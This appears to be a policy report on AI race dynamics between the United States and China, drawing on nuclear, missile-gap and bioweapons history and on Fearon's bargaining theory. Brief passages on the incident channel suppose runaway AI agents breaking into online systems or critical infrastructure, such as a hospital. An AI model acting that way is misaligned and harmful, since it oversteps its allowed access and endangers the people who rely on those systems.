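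RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) presents Breakwater, a game in which the United States and China compete to reach AGI first. RAND researchers built it to study when a competitor would use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks competitors will take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. They describe their results so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

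Breakwater is about preventive attack, so its players are likely to think of attacking sooner than real officials would. The number of attacks in the game would therefore be weak evidence of how likely a real one is. Comparing sessions could be more informative. If players who believe AGI is a year away attack more often than players who believe it is ten years away, and everything else is the same, the game's design can't easily explain the difference. Such a result would also be relevant to Karl Mueller's worry that a government may attack a rival it wrongly believes is close to a decisive capability.

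The US government has played similar games in private. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that starting in 2022, officials met in the White House Situation Room to work through how the United States and China might each act in an AI race. He wouldn't say how these exercises ended.

### The German bomb

Past arms races had real consequences for the people in them, and historians can now compare what those people believed with what was true. The American atomic bomb project began largely out of fear of a German one. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over.

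The fear was reasonable. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months before, Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, and its army started a uranium project that year. But in 1942 the German authorities concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and they kept the work small, with fewer than a hundred scientists. The American project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion.

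The German physicists thought they were ahead. In August 1945, British officers secretly recorded several of them at first refusing to believe the news about Hiroshima. Each side was wrong about the other, but only the Americans were afraid and raced.

By early 1944, British intelligence officers doubted that Germany had a large bomb programme, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, wanted better proof. In November 1944, an American mission called Alsos captured the papers of the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg, which showed that the Germans were still doing early experiments towards a reactor. No treaty or declaration could have settled the question during the war, so the proof had to wait until an army advanced far enough to capture it.

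The discovery hardly changed the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, left at the end of 1944 after he learned that the Germans had given up. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left for reasons of conscience. In a 1985 essay, he recalled that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work, some because they thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. Work continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

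By then the project had other purposes, so it could continue without the original fear. As early as May 1943, American planners had discussed using the first bomb against the Japanese fleet. Rotblat remembered Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real aim was to subdue the Soviet Union. The war with Japan was very bloody, so inertia alone does not explain why the project continued.

Although the belief was false, even a small chance of a German bomb was enough to justify starting the race, because the loss to the Allies would have been immense if Hitler had been the only leader with atomic bombs. That argument was much weaker by December 1944, when Rotblat left the project.

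### The missile gap

The United States had much more time to correct its belief in a "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that Emery-Xu and colleagues use as an example. The fear grew after the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile in August 1957, and Nikita Khrushchev, its leader, encouraged it by boasting that his factories were turning out rockets like sausages. American intelligence agencies published joint forecasts, and those forecasts fell as the evidence improved:

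| Date of forecast | Soviet long-range missiles expected |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 100 in 1960, and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | by mid-1961, 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) or 50 (Army and Navy) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time |
| **True number in 1961** | **4** |

In August 1960 the agencies saw much the same evidence but gave different estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force, which would operate most of America's new missiles, gave the highest estimate, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. None of them had to lie to reach these estimates. Nobody knew how many missiles Soviet factories were producing, so the early forecasts described how many they could produce, which left a great deal of room for judgement.

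American U-2 spy planes had flown over the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found little sign of a large missile force. But they had photographed only part of the country, so there could have been missiles elsewhere. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, but he didn't want to reveal the flights to make that case. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. Satellites began to return photographs that August, and within about a year they had covered enough ground to settle whether the gap existed.

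John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Weeks after he took office, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in a background briefing that there wasn't one, and the White House denied the story. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy announced that the United States was far ahead. The American buildup continued anyway, partly because of domestic politics. According to people involved in the decision, some White House advisers thought a few hundred Minuteman missiles would be enough, but McNamara believed Congress would accept no fewer than a thousand. The Air Force had wanted several thousand, so better information may have helped him refuse.

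The correction made things worse for the Soviet Union by exposing the weakness that Khrushchev's boasts had hidden. Many historians think he put missiles in Cuba in 1962 partly to catch up quickly, much as a laggard gambles in Stafford and colleagues' model. The Soviet Union then built long-range missiles so quickly that by about 1970 it had more land-based ones than the United States.

Al Bayan's *خطأ خوارزمي قد يشعل حرباً.. الذكاء الاصطناعي يختبر أمن العلاقات الأمريكية الصينية* reports an analysis in *The National Interest*, an American magazine, that uses the missile gap as an analogy for AI. The analysts note that private companies developed more than 90% of the leading AI models of 2025, which makes it hard for a government to judge what a rival country can do. They also describe an incident on 26 September in which an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship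 in the Middle East was carrying material for nuclear weapons. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials found the mistake. The United States had several years to correct its false estimate of Soviet missiles in the 1950s, but a government might have only days to correct a false report that a rival was about to finish building AGI.

### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

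In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did, and the military destroyed its stocks over the next few years. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its programme. In 1973 it began setting up Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. By the late 1980s the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

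Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head and later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon's announcement. They assumed that the Americans had only hidden their programme better. They were wrong, but the United States had given them some reason for suspicion. During the Cold War, the FBI used double agents to pass false information about American weapons research to Moscow. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, argued in 2000 that some of this material suggested that the United States had a secret germ-weapons programme and may have encouraged the Soviet one, though how much it mattered is unclear.

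Disbelieving Nixon may also have been convenient for the Soviet government. Soviet biology had fallen behind under Stalin, who had backed a crank theory of heredity. In the early 1970s, leading scientists won money and laboratories by telling the government that modern genetics could produce new weapons. With their support, the weapons programme might well have grown even if the government had trusted Nixon. The Soviet government may therefore have been what this report calls a committed racer, although it described itself as a conditional one.

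In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they didn't learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain.

Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. He saw decayed or converted buildings and concluded that the Americans had been telling the truth for twenty years. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report accusing the United States. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered it to end, but the Soviet Union had just collapsed, so his decision can't be credited to the visit. Russia never opened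 its military laboratories to foreign inspectors, and the US State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme.

### What the three cases disagree about

The German bomb and the missile gap seem to be arguments for trusting a rival more, because in both cases the Americans feared a competitor that was far behind them. The germ-weapons case seems to be an argument for trusting less. The United States renounced germ weapons, but the Soviet government didn't believe it and continued its own program, in violation of a treaty that both countries had signed.

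The cases differ partly in who misjudged whom. In the first two, the fearful side overestimated its rival. In the third, the Soviets overestimated the Americans, while the Americans underestimated the Soviets for years. Jervis's spiral model would explain the fear the Soviets claimed to feel, and his deterrence model would explain why they took advantage of American restraint.

The consequences of a mistake differed too. Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons were of little use to a country with nuclear ones, so he could give them up without trusting anyone. Restraint was the best choice for the United States even though the Soviet Union cheated. The Allies in 1942 could not safely hold back, because a German atomic bomb could have decided the war. Comparing AI with either weapon therefore implies a claim about how much a country would lose by building it second. A small suspicion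 is enough to justify hurrying if a lead in AI matters as much as a lead in atomic bombs did in 1942, but even proven cheating is not a reason to race if it matters as little as a lead in anthrax did to a nuclear power.

Better information corrected the false belief in the first two cases, and corrected Alibek's in the third, but programmes that had workers, budgets and political supporters mostly continued. This suggests that an AI developer that started racing out of fear might not stop after learning that the fear was mistaken, and that evidence about a rival is most useful before the race begins.

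These cases can't show how often such fears are justified, because historians remember the spectacular mistakes. Some suspicions were correct. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb in secret.

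## What the United States and China can tell about each other's intentions

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb, but scientists can also stop publishing because they have found nothing. American and Chinese officials face the same difficulty in interpreting each other's AI plans, budgets and speeches, because nearly all of them are consistent with more than one aim.

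Evidence about a rival is informative only if a committed racer would be more or less likely to produce it than a conditional racer. Suppose an American official puts the chance that China is a committed racer at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7. China then does something that 90% of committed racers would do, but only 60% of conditional racers. The official should multiply the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, which makes them 4.5 to 7 and raises the probability to 39%. If 85% of conditional racers would have done the same thing, the probability rises only to 31%. Real officials have to guess these percentages, and two of them can read the same document and honestly disagree.

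### Is China racing towards AGI?

China's main AI policy is about using the technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for "AI+", a programme to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The programme aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. An industry ministry official later said that more than 30% of large manufacturers now use AI, according to TRT Haber's *Çin'in yapay zeka endüstrisinin büyüklüğü 180 milyar doları aştı*. But the official also promised support for breakthroughs in advanced chips and algorithms, and early planning for "world models", AI systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will behave.

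China's leading developers are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the AI company DeepSeek, has said for years that its aim is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, chief executive of the technology company Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and said the final goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. That February, Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta each planned to spend more than that in 2025 alone.

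Jacob Helberg, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told Reuters in 2024 that China was "racing towards AGI". The best case for his view is that the companies most able to build AGI say they want to, and that the Communist Party can direct them when it chooses. In 2023 the Politburo, the Party's senior leadership, told officials to attach importance to "general artificial intelligence", although the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. In a 2025 report on the city of Wuhan, William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University argued that putting AI into factories, shops and public services gives it real-world experience to learn from, and that this is itself a path to AGI. If they are right, "AI+" is evidence that China is racing.

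In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, found little evidence that the Chinese state was trying to beat the United States to AGI or superintelligence. That year, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was fixated on AGI while China concentrated on using the AI it already had.

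There are several good reasons to doubt that China is secretly racing to build an AI that would let it dominate the world. Chinese industrial policy works largely through published documents that tell provinces and companies what to do, so a national drive that no document mentions would be hard to organise. Leading Chinese companies give away the weights of many of their models, which would be odd if they expected the technology to decide who dominates the world. The Party also has its own reasons to dislike an AI that nobody controls. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi Jinping stressed practical applications and warned of unprecedented risks.

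None of this evidence is conclusive. The Soviet Union kept its germ-weapons programme secret. A company that is behind may give its models away to win users from the leader. And a government that expects to keep control of a superhuman AI can call for human control while building one as fast as it can. Still, the public evidence about the Chinese government seems to favour Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. It doesn't show what the companies would do, or what the government would do if it came to believe AGI was close.

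Knowing whether a country is pursuing AGI or spreading today's AI also doesn't show how careful it is, because it can do either one carefully or recklessly. The evidence on China's precautions is mixed. A Chinese standards committee published a revised safety framework in September 2025 that lists loss of human control among the risks of AI. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded AI companies on safety and gave DeepSeek an F, while Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Part of the difference is that Chinese companies publish less about their testing, so outsiders can't tell whether a precaution is missing or just unreported.

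### The United States as seen from Beijing

Chinese officials have less need to guess about American intentions, because American officials often say that they are racing. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, is titled *Winning the Race*, and its introduction describes a race for "global dominance". It recommends lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and stricter enforcement of export controls. Helberg's commission had made a Manhattan-style AGI programme the first of its 2024 recommendations. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI for scientific research, and his order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project.

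Trump's statements since then have mostly pointed the same way. When he and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up an alert system for AI incidents, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that on 26 September, the day after the White House announced the agreement, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he promised never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes him telling reporters on 20 November, after returning from another meeting with Xi, that "Whoever wins SI wins". "SI" stands for "super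 intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general.

A Chinese analyst could still find reasons not to worry. The commission only advises Congress. The Action Plan has a section on spreading the use of AI, much like "AI+", and recommends that the government test advanced models for dangers to national security. At the same press conference in November, Trump said that the two countries could establish safeguards together. He also talks about winning on almost every subject, so his talk of winning in AI reveals little.

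The American government's refusal to slow down is stronger evidence that it is racing, because it had a chance to hold back. Employees of the leading American companies had asked it to help everyone slow down together, and Amodei had asked for a law. Beijing therefore has better grounds for thinking that the American government is racing than Washington has for thinking that the Chinese government is. But Beijing has much weaker grounds for thinking that the Americans would keep racing whatever China did. American officials usually give China as their reason for hurrying, which a government would do if it were racing only because of China, but also if it were set on racing anyway and wanted an excuse.

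### Export controls: protective or hostile?

Both governments give more weight to chips than to speeches when judging each other's intentions. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, saying that China was using such chips for weapons and surveillance. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in important technologies and the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". In March 2023 Xi Jinping accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression".

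An export control can protect one country and harm the other by an equal amount. In the running example from RAND's model, two restrained countries can each expect 70. If export controls lower China's chance of coming first from 50% to 30%, China can expect 58 and the United States 82. The United States would shift the odds by the same amount if it raced against a restrained China, but racing would also impose the shared risk on both countries.

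An American who wants a lead without cutting corners therefore has good reason to like the controls. But they hurt China as much as an American sprint would, apart from the risk a sprint would create for both countries, even if every American involved only wants time to be careful.

The newest controls came three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access, in which Chinese companies rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Companies headquartered outside the United States now need a licence to ship the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics.

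Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said keeping the American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said it "firmly opposes" a series of recent American restrictions (Global Times, *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*). A week earlier, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily had complained that the United States was calling for cooperation on AI while limiting technology exports to China (*中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险*, 2026).

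Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly with China while keeping its own technological advantage. Bessent would probably agree with that description. The two sides largely agree on what the policy does but disagree about whether China should regard it as a threat.

The trade in an older chip may be better evidence of what both governments want. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy Nvidia's H200, which is a generation behind the company's best. A government determined to reach AGI first, whatever the consequences, would not sell such chips to its rival. According to Bessent, China has ordered very few of them, though a government determined to reach AGI first would buy as many as it could get. Suppose that 30% of committed racers and 60% of conditional racers would pass up the chance to buy. An official who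 thought there was a 30% chance that China was a committed racer should then lower that estimate to about 18%.

Both decisions have other explanations. The American government takes a share of the revenue, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. China wants to build up its own chip industry, and some Chinese companies may already have had better chips through smuggling or rented data centres. China's lack of interest in the H200 is therefore stronger evidence against a sprint over the next year or two than against a ten-year race. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind", but Trump has conceded that China will develop its own chips if the United States doesn't supply them.

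China could learn more about American intentions from what the United States does with its lead than from the controls. Amodei has suggested spending part of a longer lead on safety. A committed racer would be unlikely to do that, so if the United States visibly slowed down once it was far enough ahead, China would have some reason to believe that the controls were protective. Trump's remark about brakes suggests that they are not.

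### Does talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Such talk, they argued, makes precautions look like delay, makes it harder for the two sides to work together, and may start the race it describes. They saw further dangers in an actual race, whoever won, and in victory itself. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the harm from race rhetoric had already begun, because American companies and politicians were justifying their own speed by pointing to a Chinese race for superintelligence, with little evidence that China was running one.

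*Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by the law professor Gilad Abiri, applies the argument to safety rules. Politicians promise that giving up the rules will bring a lasting lead, faster innovation and greater security, and Abiri thinks all three promises are false. Against the promise of a lasting lead, he points out that the gap in measured performance between the best American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A country that abolished its rules to stay ahead would give up permanent protection for an advantage that might last only months.

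Race talk can be self-fulfilling only if the two sides are conditional racers, because speeches don't change what committed racers do. If their threshold belief is 60%, officials who think their rival is 50% likely to race will hold back. If speeches and headlines raise that estimate to 65%, they will race, and the rival will then have real evidence that they are racing.

One reply is that the competition is real and would continue even if politicians stopped calling it a race. The U.S. chip export controls and Alibaba's AI budget would still exist. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA, the U.S. government's international broadcaster. Silence could even cause alarm, as it did for the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov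 when he noticed that American fission research had disappeared from journals.

The reply is correct, but Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh can accept it because they need to show only that talk changes some decisions, not that it creates the whole competition. Even that is hard to show, because politicians who oppose AI regulation for other reasons, such as its cost to companies, also have an incentive to mention China. Abiri himself says the argument about China survives because it serves powerful interests. If so, correcting American beliefs about China might change fewer votes than he would like.

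A more modest improvement would be to say which race one means. In October 2025, the Chinese Communist Party's recommendations for its next five-year plan called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. That is a competition over who will use AI in factories and sell it to others. An American official who reports it as a plan to build superintelligence first is adding a goal that the passage doesn't contain. The distinction matters because a contest to put AI into factories gives nobody much reason to skip safety tests on the next large model.

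### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments have also begun to talk about AI directly. They held their first dialogue on it in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one. When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue, and each government published its own account of what they had agreed:

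| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | to exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Alerts | a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

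The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry kept calling it AI, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out. The two texts therefore differ even on the technology's name, which should have been the easiest point to agree on. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the difference doesn't mean that only the Americans want to discuss superhuman systems.

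A more serious omission is that the White House text doesn't define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026) added in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent that broke into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face might fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

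The two sides also want different things from the talks. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three possible aims for the November round in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The first was a shared definition of serious risk. The second was rules on which incidents to report and how quickly, with consequences for failing to report. The third was to bring AI governance into a wider framework in which more countries would have a voice. The American government is unlikely to accept the third. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

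Bessent described the American aims in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. But he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

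When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Xi said that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and keep it under human control, according to the official Chinese account in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account doesn't mention military AI. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, notes that the American government hasn't explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might have to confirm every strike, or only approve the operation as a whole.

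The two governments then set 27 November as the date of the next round, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Three days before that, in the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri wrote of the talks as still to come and proposed that they cover what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). There is no confirmed public account of whether the round took place or what it produced.

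So far, all this should change either side's view of the other very little. A committed racer needs an incident channel almost as much as a conditional racer does, because neither wants to mistake a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. If 90% of committed racers and 95% of conditional racers would agree to a channel, an official who saw a 30% chance that the rival was a committed racer should lower it only to 29% after the rival agrees. Bessent made a similar point about the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition". The United States and the Soviet Union kept building missiles after they set up a hotline in 1963.

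The channel between the two governments could still prevent a war that neither wanted. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks how either country would convince the other that it was not attacking if its AI agents got into the other's infrastructure. A quick call might help, but the other side may not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

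Using the channel would also reveal more about a government's intentions than agreeing to it. A government that reported an embarrassing failure before its rival discovered it would reveal something about its systems and their weaknesses, which a government committed to racing would be more reluctant to do. But Triolo points out that neither government can send such reports reliably until it requires its own AI companies to tell it about serious incidents. Whether each government introduces that requirement may be the first real sign of how it means to use the channel.

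## Why rivals who would both gain from a deal may not reach one

Two governments could understand each other's aims perfectly and still fail to agree to slow AI development. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, tried to explain why rational states fight even though war harms both sides and both would do better to accept its likely result in advance. Much of his reasoning carries over to AI.

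### The deal that should exist

Fearon imagines two players who have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, suppose one side would win with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides cA and cB as shares of the prize. Both then prefer any deal that gives the first side a share between p − cA and p + cB. Fearon calls this the *bargaining range*. It exists even when one side is much stronger, because the deals in it then give that side more of the prize.

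An AI race also wastes value. In the running example from RAND's two-country model, with a shared risk of 15, the countries can expect 70 each if both hold back but only 55 each if both race, a combined loss of 30. But an agreement only to slow down may not be enough if one country is ahead. Suppose the leader would win a race 80% of the time. It can expect 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 − 15 = 73 from racing, and its rival can expect 37. If slowing down let the rival draw level, each could expect 70, so the leader would refuse. For both to prefer the deal, the rival would have to add something worth between 3 and 33 to the leader, such as better terms of trade.

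One objection is that some prizes can't be divided. Only one country can be first to build superintelligence, just as only one prince could take the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon replies that states can usually pay each other, link the issue to other issues or draw lots, as some Mafia bosses have done to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible prizes don't explain war on their own. Two states could toss a coin for such a prize, but the loser might fight anyway, so the difficulty is getting both to keep the agreement.

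### Reasons to hide the truth

A deal can fail because each side knows things the other doesn't. If both of Fearon's players were sure of winning, each would expect $80 from a fight, and no split could satisfy them both. The bargaining range already disappears once each thinks its chance of winning is 70%, because each then expects $50 from a fight.

Rivals can also fail to reach a deal when they agree about who would win. Suppose the first player makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and knows only that fighting would cost the second player between nothing and $40, with every amount equally likely. (These figures illustrate Fearon's general result and are not his.) The second player would certainly accept a demand for $50. It would accept a demand for $60 only if fighting would cost it more than $10, which has a three-in-four chance of being true. Since the first player expects $30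 from a fight, demanding $60 gives it an average of 0.75 × $60 + 0.25 × $30 = $52.50. This is its best option, even though it brings a one-in-four chance of a fight.

The second player could try to prevent the fight by saying how little it would lose by fighting. But it would want to claim a small loss whether or not that was true, so the first player has no reason to believe it. Fearon shows that talk in this game changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. Talk could help in Baliga and Sjöström's model because most governments wanted to match what the other did, whereas here the second player always wants a smaller demand.

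Fearon's example is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Most Russians underestimated the Japanese forces, and Japan couldn't correct them. Russia had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Cyberattacks raise the same problem. A government that has found a way into its rival's data centres can't prove this without helping the rival close the gap. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already compromised its systems.

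A state may also want to exaggerate its progress toward AGI when bargaining for a large share of the gains from AI, or understate it when it fears sabotage. A rival therefore has reason to doubt both kinds of claim.

More openness would not settle every disagreement. Fearon points out that two governments with identical information may still disagree about who would win a war because the question is too hard for them. He also knew of no clear case in which leaders in a crisis took an opponent's firmness as a sign that the opponent was militarily stronger than they had thought. If secrets about military strength were a major cause of war, such cases should exist. AI experts with much the same evidence disagree about when AGI will arrive, so even a full exchange of secrets might leave two governments expecting different winners.

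Fearon thought it far-fetched that two states in a pure stag hunt, where each would hold back if the other did, would be unable to coordinate by talking. The objection doesn't apply to Baliga and Sjöström's models, because in them each side also suspects that the other may be a committed racer.

### When power is about to shift

The other obstacle, a *commitment problem*, can arise even when neither side has secrets. Both sides want a deal now, but it fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

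In Fearon's model, a rising state and a declining state bargain over a prize that produces a benefit in every period. In each period, the rising state proposes a division, and the declining state accepts it or fights. Whoever wins a fight keeps the whole prize permanently.

The following numbers are an illustration and not Fearon's. The declining state would win a fight now with probability 0.5, but from the next period on its chance will be only 0.3. Fighting costs it 0.5, paid once. The prize is worth 1 a period, and the state values each period at 90% of the one before, so owning the prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Fighting now is therefore worth

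0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5

If the state waits, its rival will later have to offer it only as much as a fight would bring then, which is 0.3 × 10 − 0.5 = 2.5. The most the rival can do to make up for this is to hand over the whole prize in the first period. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth

1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25

and the declining state fights. How far its chances are going to fall makes all the difference:

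| Chance of winning later | Value of fighting now | Value of the best peaceful offer | Does a deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.6 | yes |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 4.15 | no |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 3.25 | no |

The turning point is about 0.44.

Some deals would leave both states better off than a fight. If the rising state gave up 46% of the prize in every period, the deal would be worth 4.6 to the declining state and 5.4 to the rising state. A fight would be worth only 4.5 to each, if both suffered equal losses from it. But both states know that from the second period on, the rising state could cut the other's share to 25% without provoking a fight.

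The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. If the declining state's chance fell from 0.5 to 0.3 in four equal steps, one per period, the rising state could always offer enough to keep the peace. Slow progress in AI could therefore shift power as far as fast progress while leaving much more room for bargaining. But if the leading model quickly builds a far better successor, the whole shift may come in a single step.

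Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 were worried about Russia's growing power. Russia might have gained by promising not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but the promise would have been worthless because a stronger Russia would have been tempted to break it. Similarly, a government could believe that its rival had no wish to conquer anybody and still fear negotiating with that rival after the rival had built AGI.

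A rising state can sometimes avoid a fight by limiting its own growth. If it held its rival's later chance of winning at 0.45, it could expect 5.5 for itself, compared with 4.5 if the rival attacked. The declining state could also prevent the fight by binding itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, because its bargaining power would then not fall. One way to do this would be to automate its retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* mentions the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions and suggests that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Automation would replace the danger of a deliberate attack with the danger of an accidental one.

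Nobody can use the theory to predict a particular war. Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why one crisis ends in war and another doesn't is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

### Sabotage as a threat

In a contest over AI, "fighting" could include a preventive attack. Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues lists possible targets, including laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, AI models and the people who build or finance them. The means range from cyberattacks and hidden sabotage to assassination and missile strikes, and any of these could lead to a larger war.

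Whether the threat is serious depends partly on what an attack would cost the attacker. In the power-shift example, the declining state would rather fight than fall to 0.3 as long as fighting costs it less than 4, or 40% of the prize's total value. A war between nuclear powers would probably cost much more than that, while secretly corrupting a rival's training run might cost very little. The main danger therefore comes from the least costly kind of attack that would work.

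An advantage to attacking first can make bargaining harder still. Suppose that whichever of Fearon's two players attacked first would win 75% of the time. Each could then expect $55 from attacking first, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon doubts that this often causes war by itself. In July 1914, European leaders thought that striking first was a huge advantage, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons until then. A first-strike advantage still shrinks the bargaining range, which makes other problems more dangerous.

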